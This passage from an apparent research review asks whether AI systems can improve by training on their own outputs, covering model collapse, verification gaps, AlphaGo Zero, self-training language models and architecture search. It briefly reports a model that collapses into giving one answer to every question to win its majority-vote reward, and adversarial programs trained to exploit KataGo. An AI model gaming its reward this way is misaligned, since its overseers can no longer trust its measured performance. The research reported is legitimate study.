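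In another experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols, using a table of probabilities to choose each symbol based only on the one before. The researchers gave a network the sequence and only part of the table, so it had to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence. Its final error matched the theoretical best for a learner that does this. The network had learned a method of estimation that the generating program did not contain. This is good evidence against the view that a network can only reproduce the process behind its training data. It is weaker evidence of general improvement because, as Finzi and colleagues stress, high epiplexity does not guarantee that the learned structure will help with any particular task.

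In a revised version of his paper, Zenil reports an experiment that supports the same reply. He took 48 hidden rules that each generate a string of bits, and gave several prediction methods only the first 16 bits of each string. A method that searched through possible rules and averaged the predictions of those that fitted got about 75% of the next 64 bits right. A small neural network trained on the same 16 bits got 54%, barely better than guessing. The search methods did better as Zenil let them consider longer rules, although the data stayed the same, so the improvement came from computation. However, he had drawn up the list of 11,250 candidate rules himself, and the correct one was always on it.

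### Model collapse

The inequality implies that a closed loop can't gain information, but not that the model must get worse. The model gets worse because of sampling error, which a normal distribution is enough to show.

Suppose the real data follow a bell curve with variance 1. Someone draws 100 values and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. They then throw the data away, draw 100 values from the fitted curve, fit another curve, and repeat. The values in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the mean of the curve they came from, so each fitted variance is on average 99/100 of the previous one. After 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original.

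Shrinking variance reduces the frequency of rare events most. A value more than three standard deviations from the mean originally came up about once in 370 draws. A curve with the same mean and 37% of the variance produces a value that far from the mean about once in 1.4 million draws.

A typical run loses more variance than the average suggests, because a few runs in which the curve happens to widen pull the average up. The median variance after 100 generations is only about 13% of the original. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1, but it doesn't stop the decline in a typical run. The median still falls to about 36%, because random shrinkage and random growth don't cancel when the changes multiply from one generation to the next.

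In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) reported the same pattern in mixtures of normal distributions and in language models. They fine-tuned each generation of a small language model on text written by the previous one. Later generations first lost the rarer features of the original text and eventually produced repetitive nonsense. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

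In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found experimentally that models got worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but that this largely stopped when the output was added to the earlier data. The bell curve shows why. If every fit uses the 100 real values and all the artificial ones produced since, the new values make up an ever smaller part of the pool. The expected variance is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/(100k²) at generation k, and the losses soon become negligible. Doubling the sample size at each generation has a similar effect, even without the original data.

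| Generation | Replace the data, 100 values each time | Keep all earlier data | Replace the data, doubling the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.985 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.984 | 0.980 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.984 | 0.980 |

Model collapse is therefore a real danger for a particular procedure, and the fairly simple remedy is to keep the old data. This prevents decay but does not improve the model. In all three columns, the curve never becomes a better description of the real data than the first fit was likely to be. To improve, a system needs some way to tell its better outputs from its worse ones.

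### The generation-verification gap

A language model can sometimes judge an answer better than it can produce one. The generation-verification gap is the amount by which a model's outputs improve when they pass through a filter based on its own judgment. Let f(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and let u(x, y) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The model also gives each answer a score v(x, y), and a function w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". The filtered model is

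f_w(y | x) = f(y | x) w(v(x, y)) / Σ f(y′ | x) w(v(x, y′))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′, and the gap is

gap = E[u] under f_w − E[u] under f

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and its filter keeps 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the filter keeps 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 40% to 64%, a gap of 0.24. If the filter kept right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however good the model was at answering. If it kept wrong answers at a higher rate, the gap would be negative. The filter doesn't use the answer key, which is needed only to measure the gap.

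*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured the gap on GSM-8K, a set of school maths word problems, and found it in some models but not others. When Qwen-1.5 models judged their answers through a multiple-choice question, the version with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) gained 7.5% in relative terms, the 14-billion version lost 6.1%, and the largest, with 72 billion, gained 4.6%. The 14-billion version gained 1.8% when it reasoned step by step before judging. The smallest Qwen-1.5 model, with half a billion parameters, lost slightly under every method, but the model of the same size in the next family, Qwen-2, gained under every method.

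A bigger model is therefore not always a better judge of its own work, and how someone prompts it for a judgment can determine whether filtering helps or hurts. The positive results are evidence against the strongest version of the claim that a network gains nothing from its own outputs, because only the model itself checked those outputs. But people wrote the questions, the judging prompts and most of the text the model learned arithmetic from.

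Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three sources of the gap. Checking a solution to a computational problem is often easier than finding one. A reader may recognise great prose without being able to write it. People, like models, can recognise a fact they cannot recall. Davidson and colleagues studied factual recall by training eight models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, using ten paraphrases of each. Because the facts were invented, they could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data.

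The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. At some points they could verify facts with accuracy well above chance but almost never gave them in answer to a question. With more training, production usually caught up. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

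After training on sentences that changed a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked, but they accepted both the old and the new answer as correct. The training text contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. This is a problem for self-training on facts that change, because a filter that accepts both answers cannot screen out the outdated one.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar order in two commercial models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked the models about stock index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which differ in how much people write about them. The models could neither produce nor recognise facts with very little coverage, could recognise but not produce those with more, and could do both for those with more still. The gap appears only for facts that appeared in the training text often enough for a model to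 recognise them but not often enough for it to recall them. This fits the data processing inequality well, because filtering can only bring out facts that were already in the training text.

For self-improvement, Davidson and colleagues define the gap as the model's accuracy in judging its own answers minus its accuracy in giving them. A model that is right 5% of the time and rejects all its answers is 95% accurate in its judgments, so its gap is 0.90, but filtering by these judgments leaves no answers to use. For questions from users, they avoid this problem by subtracting the score that always giving the same verdict would earn. The definition based on filtering is safer for judging whether a system can improve, because it measures the improvement itself.

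### Sharpening

Filtering a model's answers improves the output but doesn't change the model. If the model is then trained on the answers that passed, it tends to give such answers on the first attempt. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Audrey Huang and colleagues (2024) call this process sharpening, since the model moves probability towards answers it already rates highly. Finding its highest-rated answer may take many attempts, and training on that answer reduces the number needed later. Sharpening is a simple example of a model improving through computation, without new information about the world.

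One way to rate a model's answers is to ask it the same question many times and see which answer comes up most. Suppose a model faces two questions. On question A, it gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of three wrong answers with probability 0.2. On question B, it gives the right answer with probability 0.3, one wrong answer with probability 0.5, and another with probability 0.2. Training then moves all the probability to the most common answer, which is right for A and wrong for B.

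Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Training raises the expected pass@1 across the two questions from (0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.35 to (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. With eight attempts, the original model fails every time with probability 0.6^8 ≈ 0.017 on A and 0.7^8 ≈ 0.058 on B, so its mean pass@8 is about 0.96. After training, mean pass@8 is 0.5, because the model gives the same answer to a given question every time.

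| | Before | Partly sharpened | Fully sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer to A | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Right answer to B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Mean pass@1 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Mean pass@8 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The middle column shows the result if training only squares each probability and rescales them to add up to 1. The first attempt is already better, and the set of eight is slightly worse.

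Whether sharpening is useful depends on how often the most common answer is right. With questions like these two, full sharpening raises pass@1 only if more than a third of them are like A. The benefit also depends on how the model is used. A chatbot user wants the first answer to be right, while a mathematician with a proof checker may prefer a model that finds the proof once in a hundred tries. A higher pass@1 helps the chatbot user, but it doesn't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

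This arithmetic assumes that training on one question does not affect the others. A real network uses the same weights for every question, so practice on A might teach it a method that also helps with B. Sharpening therefore explains how self-training can help without new information, but it does not set a limit on what self-training can achieve.

### Zenil's argument against self-improvement

The most ambitious recent attempt to turn these results into an impossibility proof is Zenil's. The first version of his paper treats self-training as a sequence of models, each trained on a mixture of real data and the previous model's output. If P is the real distribution, Q_t is the model at generation t, and α_t is the share of fresh real data, the training mixture is

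α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

Zenil argues that a system on its way to an intelligence explosion must eventually rely on itself, so α_t must approach zero. He derives two kinds of failure from this. Finite samples miss rare events, so variety falls with each generation. Small errors in the mean also add up, because there is less and less real data to correct them, and the model drifts from the truth. He extends the argument to groups of models that learn from one another, and concludes that systems trained only to match the distribution of their data cannot sustain self-improvement.

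His argument makes several assumptions:

- Every output goes into the training set, whether it is good or bad. Any filter that prefers right answers breaks this assumption.
- The model copies its finite sample so closely that whatever the sample missed disappears. Real networks generalise, however, and can give some probability to sentences that were not in the sample.
- The samples don't grow, and nobody keeps the earlier data. The bell curve shows how much depends on this.
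- A vanishing share of real data means a vanishing influence.

The mathematics in the revised version shows why the last assumption does not hold in general. Leaving sampling error aside, each generation multiplies the remaining difference between the model and the real distribution by 1 − α_t, where α_t is the share of real data. If that share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original difference is left after 99 generations. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half of the difference always remains. The share approaches zero in both cases, so the result depends on the total correction over time. Sampling error can still build up as the share falls, unless the samples also grow.

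In the revised version, Zenil withdraws the claim that a shrinking share of real data must cause collapse. He had also argued that the remedy, a program that searches for short rules behind the data, could escape the data processing inequality. He now says that such a search obeys the inequality and only makes better use of what the data already imply, which is close to Finzi and colleagues' view.

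A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. A model that trains only to imitate unlimited samples of its own output can at best stay exactly as it is. With finite samples, the chance that two random outputs differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation, where N is the sample size, the same factor as in the bell curve. Imitation alone therefore does not push a model to improve, and something else has to distinguish improvements from other changes.

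Zenil tested this on his 48 hidden rules, starting from eight known bits and running 14 rounds. In the closed loop, the program used its own prediction as the next piece of evidence. Its accuracy on unseen bits ended at 54%, about where it started. When an outside source supplied one randomly chosen true bit per round, accuracy reached 99%. When the program instead requested the bit on which its remaining candidate rules' predictions differed most, accuracy reached 100%, and it found the right rule in about five rounds instead of seven. In all three loops, the program's rule fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so this fit did not indicate progress.

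The comparison is somewhat unfair to the closed loop, because the outside source supplied part of the answer. Being told "right" or "wrong" about a guess reveals the whole answer when that answer is a single bit, but far less of it when the answer is a long proof, as Turing's point about rewards and punishments implies. The difference between five rounds and seven is still informative, because it came from the program's choice of what to ask.

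Many real systems fall outside the closed loop because they have a fixed test for their output. In self-play, the rules of the game determine who won, no matter how many games the system generates. A proof checker rejects a bad proof however confident the model is, and a timing test shows whether new code runs faster. The Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, also has a fixed test. Zenil accepts that systems with such verifiers can improve. The first version of his paper limited this to systems whose formal environment contains the right answers, but the revised version also includes systems that run experiments and learn from the measurements.

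Systems that researchers call self-improving usually belong in this group too. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as repeated improvement without continuous human supervision, and allows outside verifiers and teacher models as long as the loop runs automatically. The survey also includes models that choose their own training data. One example, Craw4LLM, uses a model's scores to decide which web pages to collect. It reached over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while collecting 21% of the pages. The selection was automatic, but the text came from outside the model, much of it presumably from people.

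Systems that use another language model as the verifier are harder to classify. Zenil first argued that a learned verifier must collapse as well, but his proof covers models that imitate their own samples, which a verifier with fixed weights doesn't do. The gains on GSM-8K show that even a model's own verdicts can help. However, training may find poor outputs that the verifier rates highly, and the two models may share the same mistakes. Zenil found some evidence of shared mistakes when he compared how language models' predictions of simple digit sequences departed from those of a reference set of rules. The departures were more alike within a family of models (a correlation of 0.47) than across families (0.29), though he calls the finding exploratory. A verifier from a different family may therefore be somewhat more independent, but it can't replace a proof checker, and no comparable checker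 exists for essays or poems.

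## Experiments in self-play and self-training

The best-known test of whether a system can improve by learning from its own outputs is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind described in 2017. It plays Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround more territory, and it trained without any human games. An earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, had learned partly from human experts' games, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

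### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move. The network takes in the current position and the recent moves. It gives a probability p for each possible next move and an estimate v of the result, where 1 is a certain win and −1 a certain loss. Its weights start out random, so its first estimates are worthless. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle of four steps:

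1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network rates that position, and the rating goes into the running average of every move that led there.
2. The program chooses a move, favouring those that received the most simulations.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. The result z is 1 for the winner's positions and −1 for the loser's.
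4. Training adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π, the share of simulations that each move received, and v closer to z.

The error that the last step reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over the possible moves. There is also a small penalty on large weights.

The search has to divide its simulations between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. In each position it takes the move with the highest value of

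Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average rating so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of visits it has had, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the position has had 100 visits. A move with P = 0.5, 60 visits and an average of 0.10 scores about 0.18. A move with P = 0.1, 3 visits and an average of 0.05 scores 0.30, so the search tries it next, although the network gave it a low probability. If it keeps leading to good positions, it may end up with 700 of the 1,600 simulations. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move from 0.1 towards 0.44.

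The search usually finds much stronger moves than the network would choose alone, because it combines many of the network's ratings with exact knowledge of the position each move leads to. Training gives the network part of that advantage, which makes the next search stronger. This resembles a generation-verification gap that reappears after every round.

In the first run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master had used the same learning method but started from human games and hand-designed features, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

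AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design, so these matches alone do not show that self-play works better than learning from people. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a second network, with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero, to predict the moves of human experts. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professional moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. This is strong evidence against the claim that a network gains nothing from its own outputs.

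### What people still supplied

Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That is true of the training games, but people supplied most of the other inputs. Silver and colleagues report that they gave the program the complete rules of Go and a scoring system designed for computers. They also matched its input to the shape of the board and used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. People also chose the goal, the tree search, the learning rule and an architecture borrowed from image recognition.

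To measure how much the architecture mattered, the researchers trained four networks on the same self-play games. The newer type of network added over 600 points to the Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, and merging two separate networks into one added roughly another 600. Under the Elo formula, a 600-point lead means winning about 97% of games.

The search mattered even more. The finished program had a rating of 5,185, but its network playing without search had a rating of only 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. The network surpassed human players in combination with a search procedure that people wrote, so it is somewhat misleading to say that a neural network taught itself to play better than any person.

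As in noughts and crosses, though, nobody told the program which strategies were good. During training it found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to favour variations unknown to them. It learned "ladders", a pattern of captures that human beginners learn early, only late in training. The program also selected its own successors, with a new network taking over the self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far.

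*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the method depended on Go. It stopped using rotations and reflections of the board, and applied nearly identical settings to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The goal also had to account for draws, which can occur in chess. The program, AlphaZero, overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in under two. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 specialised processors were generating the games.

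In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo. Chess programmers objected that the fixed thinking time and small memory had handicapped Stockfish. The final version of the paper, published in 2018, reported 1,000 games against Stockfish under fairer conditions, of which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

AlphaZero is a general learning method, but the researchers trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. For each new game, someone had to provide the rules and restart training from random weights.

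### Weaknesses that self-play left behind

A program can beat every strong opponent who plays normally and still have serious weaknesses. There was some hope that self-play would remove them, since idealised forms of it provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by a method much like AlphaZero's. They trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

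The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while some of the adversary's doomed stones were still on the board. Under the computer scoring rules, KataGo lost its territory because of those stones. Human players would have removed them, so this is a fairly weak result. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

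The second adversary, which is much harder to dismiss, lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

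The rules would have scored every one of these games correctly, so the verifier was not at fault. Such positions presumably came up too rarely in KataGo's self-play for training to correct how it evaluated them. A sound verifier can correct only the mistakes that occur during training, and in self-play the system largely determines which mistakes those are.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, then began a small share of the self-play games from hand-written positions that contained the trap, and the original adversary stopped winning. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries that beat the corrected program, one of them in 56% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They then spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against an adversary and the adversary against KataGo. A new adversary, trained with less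 than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. A person could learn to counter these variations on the ring from one simple lesson.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a different type of network, and it had the same weakness. They think self-play is a likely cause, because a program gains little from exploring when its opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way. They did not test this directly, for instance by training against a varied population of opponents. Even so, the results are good evidence that self-play can leave a very strong system with large weaknesses, and that further training by the same general method does not reliably fix them. People decided to look for this weakness, although another learning program found it.

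### Language models that set their own tasks

Most language model tasks have no fixed rules that determine the result, as Go does. Programming comes close, because a computer can run the code and check the output. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues used such checks to train a single model both to set tasks and to solve them.

A task consists of a short Python program, an input and an output. The model writes the program and the input, and a program executor runs them to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that gives the output, or write a program that fits several examples, and the executor checks its answer. The model's reward for setting a task is zero if all attempts at the task succeed or all fail. Otherwise it is 1 minus the success rate, so a task that the model solves in two attempts out of eight gives a reward of 0.75. This pushes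 the model towards setting tasks that are hard but possible.

Zhao and colleagues started from versions of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The average score of the 7-billion-parameter programming model on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. Most of the gain was in mathematics, which the training tasks did not directly cover. A general model of the same size rose from 39.8% to 46.8%, while a model from another family, Llama 3.1, gained only about three points. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model levelled off after about 200 training steps, when the larger ones were still improving.

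The "zero" in the name refers only to the tasks. The base models had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, and people designed the puzzles, the rewards and the executor. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, later tested the released general model on word problems that use tables. It got 68.8% right, compared with 91.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained model of the same size. They warn that the comparison is not controlled, because the two models were trained differently from the start, but it suggests that practice on self-made puzzles had not replaced ordinary training.

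Chengsong Huang and colleagues went further in *R-Zero* (2025) by doing without the executor. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes the label for training. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's main reward is

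1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

A question receives a reward of 1 if the Solver's answers split evenly, and 0.2 if 90% of them agree. Over three rounds, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 49.1%.

This reward favours questions on which the Solver's answers vary, and the majority vote used to label them is least reliable on those questions. Checks by a stronger model showed that the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. In longer runs the scores eventually dropped, sooner in small models than in large ones. Yang and colleagues count a process as self-improvement only if each round builds on the last, a standard that R-Zero meets for only a few rounds.

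### Outside checkers and the model's own votes

Gains from self-play and self-training are well established where results can be checked reliably, as in Go or code, but they are weaker and less stable where a model judges itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model whenever its answer to a mathematics question matched the majority of its own answers. At first this worked about as well as training with the correct answers. With longer training on harder questions, accuracy suddenly collapsed because the model had begun to give the same answer to every question, which always matched the majority and so earned the full reward.

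AlphaGo Zero could not raise its reward this way, since two sides cannot both win a game by agreeing. Shafayat and colleagues found that they could avoid or delay the collapse by stopping early, by taking the votes from an earlier, fixed version of the model, or by using easier questions. But someone has to know when to stop, and the reward does not show when collapse is coming, so in practice this requires keeping some questions with known answers to test the model.

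Qi and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when it trains on its own marking instead of an answer key. They used "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from their statements. A program generates the puzzles, so each has one known answer. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight. In the self-judged runs, the model produced several answers, marked them itself and trained to prefer those it had marked correct. In some of these runs, it also criticized and revised its answers. In the comparison runs, the researchers used an answer key to mark the answers. The table gives the best accuracy after one round of training.

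| Size of model | Before | Model marks its own answers | Answer key marks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model got about an eighth of the gain that the answer key made possible, and the largest got nearly nine-tenths. This suggests that self-judgment becomes more useful as models improve, though the evidence covers only three sizes from one family. The middle column also slightly overstates the results because it shows the best of several settings. Three of the five settings made the smallest model worse, and identifying them required the answer key.

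Extra rounds of training helped less when the model judged its own answers than when it used an answer key. Qi and colleagues put the gap between the two methods at roughly 8 to 13 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, but the larger figure compares one self-judged round with two answer-key rounds. In like-for-like comparisons, the gap was 4 to 6 points after one round and 8.5 points after two rounds of increasing difficulty (44.8% against 53.3%). When they repeated self-judged training on the easy puzzles, the best score was 43.3% after two rounds and 44.1% after three, and three of the four settings for the third round ended below 43.3%. Using the answer key for the third round instead brought the model to 52.6%.

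The method helped less with ordinary mathematics and science questions, many of which have no answer that a program can check. After training on 20,000 of them, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on one set of competition problems and fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on school word problems. The researchers think the model could not reliably tell a sound argument from a plausible but flawed one. They also found that the rate of success within 32 attempts (pass@32) barely changed on the puzzles, as one would expect if training mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

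### New abilities or better odds

That last result is part of a wider dispute that also covers training with correct answers. Companies now routinely improve language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models solve many more problems on the first attempt, but they might only be doing more reliably what the base model could already do.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They gave each model up to hundreds of attempts at each problem, and more than a thousand in some tests. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, one base model solved every problem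 its trained version solved, plus four more.

Yue and colleagues checked whether a base model might reach correct numerical answers by guessing when given enough tries. They read the reasoning behind its rare successes on school word problems and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, so guessing is not the main explanation, at least for easy mathematics. They also found that a model could solve new problems after training on a stronger model's written solutions, which suggests that the limit lay in this kind of reinforcement learning and not in the network.

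Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had been too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. On some logic puzzles, the starting model failed on every attempt, while the trained one solved nearly all. On several mathematics tests where the starting model was already good, the trained model did no better, or even did worse, when both were allowed many attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Reinforcement learning seems to add most on tasks on which a model has had little training, and long training on varied tasks gives it more chances to do so. But Liu's starting model had already learned from the solutions of a much larger model, so the experiment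 provides little evidence of what a base model could achieve alone.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve any problem. Whether it "could already" solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts the researcher allows. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has about a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256. An untrained AlphaGo Zero also gives every legal move some probability and would play a brilliant game given enough attempts, but few people would say that its training merely made an existing ability more reliable. The findings of Yue and colleagues are still important because a few hundred attempts is practical.

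### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on some of these gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with several kinds of reward and tested it on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points. Rewarding the model's own most common answer raised it by 27.1, rewarding wrong answers by 24.1, and giving rewards at random by 21.4. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

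A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the skills it needed. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code that it does not run, and that it is more accurate when it reasons this way. Training made the habit more frequent even when the rewards were random. They traced the effect to a part of the learning rule that limits how far each update can change the model, which tends to favour outputs that are already likely. The rule, which people designed, therefore improved the model without useful feedback from the verifier.

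The result casts doubt on the rest of this literature, much of which relies on Qwen models. Training with random rewards matched most of the 27.1-point gain from majority voting, so that gain is weak evidence of successful self-training. Random rewards might also have produced the early gains that Shafayat and colleagues reported and some of those in *Absolute Zero*. The doubt applies less to the knights-and-knaves results, since they come mainly from Gemma models on freshly generated puzzles.

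In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025) also suggested that the random rewards may partly have helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B to recall problems from its training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, but it never did so on a newer set of problems. The MATH-500 problems had therefore very probably been in its training data. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, accurate rewards steadily improved the model, while random and wrong rewards did not. This is the better test of learning, and it supports the view that a sound verifier matters.

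### Learning to check answers

A verifier's feedback can train a model to judge answers as well as to produce them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, compared the two uses on instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models. In one run, they rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems. In the other, they rewarded a model only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right.

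The models trained only to check solutions solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. Averaged over six tests, the checking models scored 21.7% against the solving models' 20.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, 29.5% against 28.5% at 3 billion, and 38.4% against 38.9% at 7 billion. At the largest size, the checking model used about a quarter as much text to reach its answers. Training to solve problems was less helpful for checking. It left the smallest model's accuracy in judging another model's solutions at about 46%, while training to check raised it to 62%. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best averages at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

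The experiment suggests that judging and producing answers draw on some of the same skills, and that practice at one can improve a model at the other. The training still depended on human input, because the labels "right" and "wrong" came from comparing each solution with a reference answer. The size of the effect also calls for some caution. One of the six tests was a 2025 mathematics competition that took place after Alibaba had released the models, so they could not have memorised it. On that test, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 11.7% of the problems after learning to check solutions and 18.1% after learning to solve problems.

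## Experiments in which programs design learning systems

In the experiments on self-play and self-training, people still designed the networks and the rules for correcting their weights. Other researchers have had programs do some of that design work. Their experiments test a weaker version of the first claim, that a program cannot find a better learning system than people have found.

### A network that designs networks

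Architecture search is an automated search for the structure of a neural network. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, traces its modern revival to Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. They had one network, the controller, design others to sort the pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. Each round had four steps:

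1. The controller writes out a network as a series of choices. For each layer it picks the height, width and number of the filters (small grids of weights that slide across the picture) and the earlier layers that feed into it.
2. A program builds that network and trains it, going through 45,000 labelled pictures 50 times.
3. The program tests the network on 5,000 other pictures. The reward is the accuracy cubed.
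4. The learning rule makes the controller's choices more likely if the reward was above the recent average, and less likely if it was below.

For a controller weight θ, the last step is

θ ← θ + η × (R − b) × d log P/dθ

where R is the reward, b is the running average of earlier rewards, P is the probability the controller gave to the choices it made, and η is again the step size. Cubing the accuracy exaggerates small differences between good networks. Accuracies of 90% and 92% become rewards of 0.73 and 0.78.

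In the simplest version, the controller had 64 options for the filters in each layer. Fifteen layers allow about 10^27 combinations, before counting the connections between layers. The controller tried 12,800 networks, which were trained 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. According to the survey, the search took two weeks. The best resulting network mislabelled 3.65% of the test pictures. The closest comparable human design mislabelled 3.74%, and a version of that design with a technique that Zoph and Le had left out mislabelled 3.46%.

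People contributed more to these results than a reader would guess from these figures. When the controller chose only filters and connections, its best network had an error rate of 5.50%. When it also chose how far each filter moves at a time, the error rose to 6.01% because it had more possibilities to search. The researchers then fixed two places for layers that shrink the picture and grouped the other layers in threes, so that the controller had only 13 groups to design. This lowered the error to 4.47%. Finally, they added 40 filters to every layer themselves, which lowered the error to 3.65% but made the network larger than the human design it narrowly beat.

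### Random search as a control

Zoph and Le tested what the controller contributed by replacing it with random choices on a second task, predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. The controller found better networks than random search did, and its lead held across more than one design.

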